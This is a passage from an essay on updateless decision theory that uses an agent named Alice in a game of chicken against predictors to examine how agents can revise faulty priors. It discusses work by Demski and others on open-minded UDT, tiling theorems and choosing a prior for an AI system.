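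*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also has its imaginary critic argue that any departure from updatelessness gives an agent an incentive to make itself more updateless. Demski answers that an agent with a broad prior might alter itself out of ignorance. The incentive depends on the agent's prior, so it can't show that the prior should become permanent. If Alice binds herself to daring at 1/20, normal predictors will believe her, but she will lose 1.5 per game if 1/4 turns out to be right.

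### Persuading oneself

Alice can persuade herself to swerve. Suppose her prior is 1/20, she sees a predictor dare, and she starts to look for a better principle. She knows that any prior above 1/10 would let her swerve. Applying indifference to a list of two types of predictor gives her such a prior, but applying it to a list of eleven doesn't. She notices that the shorter list is more natural, adopts it, and swerves.

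She may believe every step of this and still reason badly, because she stops looking once she finds a principle that lets her swerve. Suppose each principle she considers has a one in five chance, independently of the others, of both seeming reasonable to her and giving a prior above 1/10. If she considers only one, she will probably go on daring. If she considers up to ten, stopping when one lets her swerve, her chance of finding one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone who heard only her final argument wouldn't know about the other principles, up to nine, that she rejected first.

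If normal predictors foresee this habit, they will dare. Under her prior of 1/20, her expected payoff is then −1 per game instead of −0.5, even though nobody has deceived her. She now acts like an agent that follows its latest evidence, except that she also has to find a principle to justify each swerve.

### Safeguards and their costs

Alice could set a deadline, so that no revision affects her policy once the predictor has moved. Normal predictors would then gain nothing by daring in the hope that she would reconsider, and she couldn't search for a convenient principle as the car approached. But if she discovered a real fault after the deadline and moved to 1/4, she would still have to dare, losing 1.5 on average by her new prior. A deadline gives up some ex ante optimality for protection, as unexploitable open-mindedness does, but it gives up less because she can still act on anything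 she discovers in time, including new possibilities. It doesn't protect her from an opponent who presents his arguments early, and it works only if she will keep to it when she badly wants to swerve.

She could instead decide what counts as a fault before she knows what is at stake. For example, she might resolve to give up a principle only if it rests on an unrepresentative sample, gives inconsistent answers or contains a mistake in reasoning. This prevents her from choosing standards to suit the result. But she chooses them when she knows least about the problems she will face, and she would have to ignore a serious fault that wasn't on her list. An opponent who knows the list can also design arguments to meet its criteria. If she allows herself to revise the list, she needs a safeguard for those revisions too.

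Another possibility is to require her to defend a principle without referring to the case in front of her. Suppose she says that her hunches make rare things seem five times rarer than they are, which would raise her probability from 1/20 to 1/4. She then has to correct her other hunches in the same way, and perhaps pay more to insure her house against fire. Having to apply a principle everywhere makes it harder to use as an excuse. But a strict version of this requirement would exclude her actual reason for holding 1/4, which concerns the processes that produce predictors. A weaker version would let her mention those processes but not her payoffs or the move she has just seen. She would lose little by following it, although it wouldn't stop her from trying one principle after another. Keeping a record of the principles she rejected would help with that.

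She could also ask a friend to judge her criticism of the hunch without telling him which policy the criticism favours. He would then have no motive to reach a particular answer, and he may know of considerations that an opponent left out. But this takes time, he may be no better at judging principles than she is, and he can be misled if she passes on only the arguments she has heard.

These precautions matter most when someone stands to gain from the revision. Alice found the fault in her hunch before she had met or heard of any predictor, so no opponent had chosen her arguments and she would have met any deadline. But she knew her payoffs, and the thought of a crash may have made her look harder for faults in 1/20 than in a prior that let her swerve. Well before any predictor moved, she could ask a friend who didn't know the payoffs to check her claim that stories are a poor sample of predictors.

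## Can an agent plan in advance for finding better principles?

So far, Alice has committed herself before finding the fault in her prior. If she suspects in advance that her prior may be faulty, she can include in her policy what to do if a different principle turns out to be right.

### A plan with a clause for each principle

Suppose Alice can't decide between principle A, which gives p = 1/20, and principle B, which gives p = 1/4. She thinks A has an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, and she expects to learn which is right before she meets a predictor. She now has four policies to compare.

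| Policy | If A is right | If B is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| Give way to a daring predictor | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare unless B proves right | −0.5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Dare only if B proves right | −1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |

The best policy is to dare unless B proves right, which is worth

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.6.

If Alice had to act without finding out, she would always dare, because her probability that the predictor is crazy would be 0.8 × 1/20 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.09, just below the threshold of 1/10. Finding out improves her result by 0.3 on average.

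The plan is dynamically consistent even if she gives way. When B proves right, she does what she intended to do in that case, and she still thinks the plan was best by the prior she used to choose it. Because she gave probabilities to the principles themselves, revising her principles is ordinary learning. She moves from 0.09 to 1/4 by conditionalizing on the discovery that B is right. Since she trusts that discovery in advance, she satisfies the reflection principle, and a bookmaker can't exploit her.

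She doesn't have to be certain of finding the right principle. If her chance of finding it is c, whichever principle is right, the plan is worth −1.3 + 0.7c. This is better than always daring as long as c is above 4/7, or about 57%.

### What the predictor responds to

The figure of −0.6 also assumes that normal predictors respond to what Alice will do under the principle that proves right. If A is right, they foresee that she will dare and they swerve, even though she would have given way if B had been right.

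*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how much can depend on an assumption like this. It uses a variant of Omega's coin toss, which decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays it $100 if the coin lands tails and the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The coin may be biased, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

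If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, an updateless agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. But Omega might consider how likely the agent was to pay across every sequence of practice tosses it could have seen. An updateless agent should then ignore the practice tosses and always pay. It acts on evidence only if Omega also takes that evidence into account.

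The same is true of Alice's discovery about principles. Suppose normal predictors don't know which principle will prove right. Each imagines her under a principle drawn at random, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and swerves only if the imagined Alice would dare. Suppose also that she plans to dare unless B proves right. If A is right, she dares, but one normal predictor in five imagines her giving way and dares too, so they crash. Her average in that case falls to −2.4. If B is right, her average rises to −0.4, because most normal predictors swerve even though she gives way. The plan's overall average is −2.

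The policy of always daring is still worth −0.9 against these predictors, so it is now her best option. She should go on daring even after she discovers B is right. So planning for a better principle doesn't guarantee that she will be free to act on it.

### Where the 80% comes from

Alice needs a reason for giving A a probability of 80%. If the figure is a hunch, it has the same problem as her earlier 1/20. She could look for a principle for weighing principles, but she might be unsure about that too, and each new level of uncertainty would need its own prior.

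In the original game this regress does little harm. Let q be the probability that B is right. Always daring is worth −(0.5 + 2q), always giving way is worth −1, and daring unless B proves right is worth −(0.5 + 0.5q). The third plan is best for any q between 0 and 1, so Alice can choose it without settling on a value for q, provided she will learn in time whether B is right.

The value of q does matter if she loses something by finding out. The answer is worth 0.3 to her when q is 0.2, but only 0.03 when q is 0.02. If she would lose 0.1 by inquiring, she has to decide whether q is above 1/15. She can reasonably stop the regress when a further question wouldn't change what she does, though she isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

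Her claim that A has an 80% chance of being "right" is also unclear. She might mean that one predictor in twenty really is crazy, which is a claim about predictors that she would investigate by gathering evidence. She might mean that 1/20 is the prior she ought to have. An objective Bayesian can make sense of this, but Levi thought that rules for setting probabilities were neither true nor false, so on his view she would have nothing to be 80% sure of. Finally, she might mean that A is the principle she would accept after more thought. That is a fact about her, so she can give it a probability, but then an opponent could make B right by persuading her to accept it.

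### Principles that aren't on the list

Alice can't write a clause for a principle she has never thought of, but she can include a general one: "If I find good reason to adopt some other principle, I will follow the policy it supports." If the new principle gives p = 1/2, then by that figure the clause gets her −1 instead of the −5 expected from always daring. If it gives p = 1/100, she goes on daring and loses nothing by having the clause. Following the new principle is never worse than ignoring it, judged by that principle's own value of p.

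This general clause amounts to a decision to be open-minded. Its appeal depends on her adopting only principles that improve on her old ones, and she can't judge its value without some idea of how often the principles she adopts will be improvements. She may make a rough estimate, as someone might estimate how often a trusted adviser gives good advice, but she won't be able to use it to predict which principles she will adopt.

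Even a principle an agent can describe may lead to a prior too detailed for it to plan for. An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an agent that trusts its later beliefs will automatically use them when it learns what they are, so it never needs a separate procedure for changing its prior. Demski answers that to consider every way its later beliefs might turn out, the agent must fit all of them inside its present beliefs, and it may not have room if the later beliefs are as rich or richer.

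Suppose an agent has opinions about just ten unrelated statements and rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.1. Tomorrow it could hold any of 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) sets of opinions. To plan for each set separately, it would need about 26 billion probabilities, but it has room for only ten.

Demski and colleagues meet the same problem in logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method covers more claims each day, and a statement listing all of tomorrow's probabilities is far longer than any statement that has a probability today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra requirements for very long statements, so that each day's change in belief can count as conditionalization. Demski and colleagues think this solves the size problem, but they list several other problems that remain.

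The critic concedes that an agent with limited computing power might have to replace its prior instead of planning for every replacement, but sees this as a shortcut, since an agent with unlimited computing power would still plan for everything at the start. Demski thinks the problem is more basic, because the starting prior may be a bad guide to which discoveries the agent should act on.

### Omega's weekly visits

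Demski illustrates the point with a case in which Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have handed over $100 after tails. An updateless agent with a fifty-fifty prior sees the same good deal each time, so it pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it knows didn't happen.

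Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. He later admitted that the example persuades mainly those who already share the intuition. His Lizard World example is clearer. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but a broad prior can also let imaginary lizards determine what an updateless agent does on Earth.

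He considers two conditions that would prevent this. Let P₀ be the agent's starting prior and Pₙ the result of conditionalizing P₀ on everything the agent has learned by time n.

- **Learning-UDT**: for every n, there is a time after which the agent always does what an updateless agent with the prior Pₙ would do.
- **Eventual Learning**: at each time t, the agent is updateless with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit but may lag behind t.

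Learning-UDT includes the case n = 0, so the agent must also end up doing what its starting prior recommends. The agent can meet this condition only if the starting prior and all the updated priors eventually agree about what to do. This rules out a starting prior in which the lizards' rewards affect the agent's decisions forever.

Eventual Learning changes how the agent decides instead of restricting its prior. Suppose the agent's prior in week t includes what it learned in the first t/10 weeks. The result of the toss, which it learned in week one, then enters the prior in week ten, so the agent pays Omega for nine weeks, $900 in total, and then stops. A longer lag between learning something and adding it to the prior would keep more of the advantage of being updateless, while with no lag the agent would follow its evidence.

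The critic rejects both conditions, because an agent that eventually acts on its evidence is dynamically inconsistent, and an agent whose prior excludes lizards needs a reason to think that reality excludes them. Demski grants for now that reality might contain lizards. He also doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a norm of rationality. He uses it to show that being updateless can conflict with learning, even though decision theorists implicitly assume learning whenever they say that an agent "knows" which problem it faces.

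Eventual Learning would partly replace principle revision for Alice. In a long series of games, her prior for later games would reflect the results of earlier ones. If 25 of her first 100 predictors were crazy, her estimate of 1/20 for the chance that a predictor is crazy would probably rise. But it would not change if her prior treated the predictors as independent, each with a fixed 1/20 chance of being crazy, because the first 100 would then be no evidence about the next. To correct that kind of prior, she has to find fault with the prior itself.

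### Two candidates for the human prior

The critic and Demski then suppose that people know the right utility function for an AI system and how to make it updateless, and only have to choose its prior. The critic would give it exactly the human prior, because with a broader one it would sacrifice what people value for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and with a better informed one it might refuse bargains they would endorse.

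But nobody knows exactly what the human prior is. Suppose people have narrowed it down to P₁ and P₂, and only the AI will be able to work out which is correct. If P₁ is correct, an updateless AI that kept giving each a weight of one half might still cause a catastrophe. The critic agrees that the AI should learn which candidate is correct and act on the answer.

Demski replies that people, like this AI, are still working out which prior they should use, so they should change it as they learn more. He describes this as uncertainty about which beliefs people "normatively endorse", and thinks it calls for a standard for priors that goes beyond accuracy. Alice's uncertainty about A and B fits this description.

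One reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent would learn the answer anyway. If it could find out which of two envelopes contained money, its best policy would be to find out and open that one. Alice's plan to dare unless B proves right works the same way. Demski answered that this holds only if the agent's actions in one possible world don't matter in the others.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a numerical example in which an AI is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and will learn the truth within seconds of starting up. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. In the table's middle column, the AI's utility depends only on what it does in the actual world. In the last column, people care just as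 much about what it would have done in the other possible world.

| The AI's policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

If both worlds count, always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, which averages 100. Making whichever one people value is worth 100 or 90 respectively, which averages 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

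Demski calls hypotheses like those in the last column "nosy neighbors". They can hold even if other possible worlds aren't real, because someone in the actual world might simulate the other one in detail, or people might care about structures that exist only in mathematics. He thinks the argument applies equally to uncertainty about the correct prior. The trouble there comes from hypotheses like Lizard World, in which what happens depends on what the agent does elsewhere. The predictors that imagine Alice under a random principle have the same effect on her. What she would do if B were right affects what happens to her when A is right, so she does best by ignoring what she discovers.

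In reply to *Geometric UDT*, a reader argued that if people care equally about both worlds, they should make rainbows, since rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the even split represents what people value. But if it represents their ignorance of what they value, he thinks they should prefer a policy that they know is better by their true values, whatever those are.

His remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. In an early sketch in the 2024 essay, Omega visits five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails, rather than the average. It should then pay twice, ending with $20,500 or $300. In the 2025 version, the default is whatever the agent would do if it simply followed its evidence. The agent looks for policies that improve on the default for every hypothesis and picks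 the one with the largest product of gains. In the puppy example, the default is to make whichever people value. When both worlds count, any policy that is better for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so the AI keeps to the default and acts on what it learns.

Demski points out that the method works poorly when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. It also requires a list of hypotheses at the start. Alice could use it to be fair to A and B, but it wouldn't help her with a principle she has never thought of.

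### Is the fault in the prior?

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, doubted that Demski had found a problem with learning. He pointed out that an agent that follows its evidence can also have a bad prior. Such an agent might give a high probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for avoiding apples. It would then never eat an apple, and nothing it observed would change its mind. A reasonable prior would presumably give such gods little probability, and Dai suggested it would give the lizards little probability too. He thought working out what priors are and what they should contain was a task for philosophy. He saw nothing wrong with paying Omega every week.

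Demski answered that updateless agents have a worse and less tractable form of the problem, though he agreed that it was close to a philosophical problem. The disagreement matters less for Alice than for an agent facing lizards. If her prior is at fault, the natural remedy is to reflect on it, and she has done that. Dai's reply leaves open how an agent should act while its philosophy is unfinished, especially if it has already made commitments.

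Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these problems, raised a different objection, arguing that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones before the agent has made them. An agent that updates on something exposes itself to anyone who would punish it for doing so, but if it refuses to update, it may never correct its mistakes. Updating only on which beliefs it endorses doesn't help, because that is also a fact about the world that others can punish it for responding to.

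A predictor could easily do this to Alice. Suppose every normal predictor dares against anyone whose plan depends on which principle proves right. If she plans to dare unless B proves right, she will crash into every predictor when A is right and give way to every predictor when B is right. The plan is then worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−1), or −8.2.

Demski was willing to assume such punishments away to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still worked tolerably when they occurred. He hoped that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time, and so gain something from being updateless without losing too much in any one outcome. Soto replied that the agent would still face the same choice on each occasion. He recommended studying people's actual priors and environments, where they may be able to tell which updates are likely to be safe.

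Soto's objection seems correct as a claim about every possible environment. But a predictor could just as well punish people for refusing to revise, so the objection doesn't show that Alice should refuse. She needs evidence about which predictors are common, and nothing in the original game suggests that any of them punish people who reflect.

### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that plans ahead may decide it would do better to stop revising. Macé and colleagues think at least one of their three reasons for closing one's mind must then apply: the computation required, the risk of acquiring beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or the way others respond to open-minded agents. They left a rigorous treatment for later work because it would require a model of what an agent believes about its own future beliefs. Alice's two principles provide a simple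 model of this kind. Her inquiry into A and B is worth 0.3, so she should skip it and always dare if its downsides outweigh that. She should also always dare if her chance of identifying the right principle is below 4/7, because her reflection would mislead her too often.

How others respond can matter too. Suppose A is right and a fraction m of normal predictors dare because they can't tell what Alice will conclude. Daring unless B proves right is then worth −(0.6 + 7.6m), which falls below −0.9 once m is above about 4%, so even a few confused predictors make her better off with a policy that anyone can predict. Since she is comparing averages, any reason for refusing to reconsider must outweigh the benefit of acting on the right principle.

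The agent chooses which policy to lock in using everything she now knows about principles, including her doubts, so none of this supports her binding herself to whatever her first prior recommended.

### What Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove

Decision theorists also ask whether an agent would want to replace its decision rule. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep theirs. *Understanding Trust* gives several such theorems, which it describes as sketches. In the paper's terms, a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it.

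Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Suppose a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron to make sure it will dare tomorrow. It would do equally well by pretending to use the iron and then daring tomorrow anyway, so it has no reason to prefer the rewiring. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

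They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. It would then have a reason to rewire itself, so they assume in the second theorem that such problems don't arise.

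The third theorem comes closest to real trust. The agent knows that it will follow its rule later, but not which actions the rule will select. Under several assumptions, it still doesn't prefer to alter itself. One assumption is that each alteration changes a single response and can't trigger further alterations. Another is that the agent knows, or overestimates, how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

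These theorems calculate every expected value from the same fixed prior. They support Alice's plan to dare unless B proves right, because an agent that has chosen the best policy by its prior gains nothing by also restricting its later choices. But they don't show that she should keep giving A a probability of 0.8 if she finds a fault in that figure. They also don't apply to predictors that treat a closed-minded agent better than an open-minded one that would act in the same way.

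In logical induction, an agent's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to think. The authors call such a prior "terrible" and doubt that the agent should do what it would have committed to at that stage. They would like it to act as though it had updated whenever that would benefit it, but they don't yet know how to achieve this for uncertainty about mathematics.

### How early should the plan begin?

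*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) is more critical, arguing that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a mistaken belief, and that the problem gets worse the earlier the standpoint from which an updateless agent plans. On the strictest view, the agent should honour the commitments it would have made before it existed, when it knew only what it could work out by pure reason. If it also plans by its early mathematical beliefs, it may follow a foolish strategy forever because of one early error.

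In the essay's alternative, the agent chooses a policy using everything it knows now and commits to it from now on. Alice does something similar when she plans with her present doubts about A and B instead of trying to reconstruct an earlier prior. But if she later discovers principle C, which her commitment didn't cover, she faces the original question again. The essay also acknowledges that an agent able to alter itself might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing. It suggests that a carefully designed prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent became more intelligent, but doesn't say how to construct one.

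*Coherent Care*, a later essay that favours updateless planning, accepts part of this criticism. A theory that tells agents to follow their evidence needs only their current state of mind, whereas an updateless theory also needs a prior, which the essay calls "a real cost of UDT". The difficulty grows when an agent's concepts change, since its first prior may not cover the possibilities it later considers. The essay mentions one solution, which is to make the prior part of the agent's current state, alongside its updated probabilities. Alice would then have two probabilities that the predictor is crazy, one she plans with and one she has after seeing the predictor move. If she discovered principle C, she could revise the first without waiting for evidence, even if she hadn't foreseen C when she made her plan.
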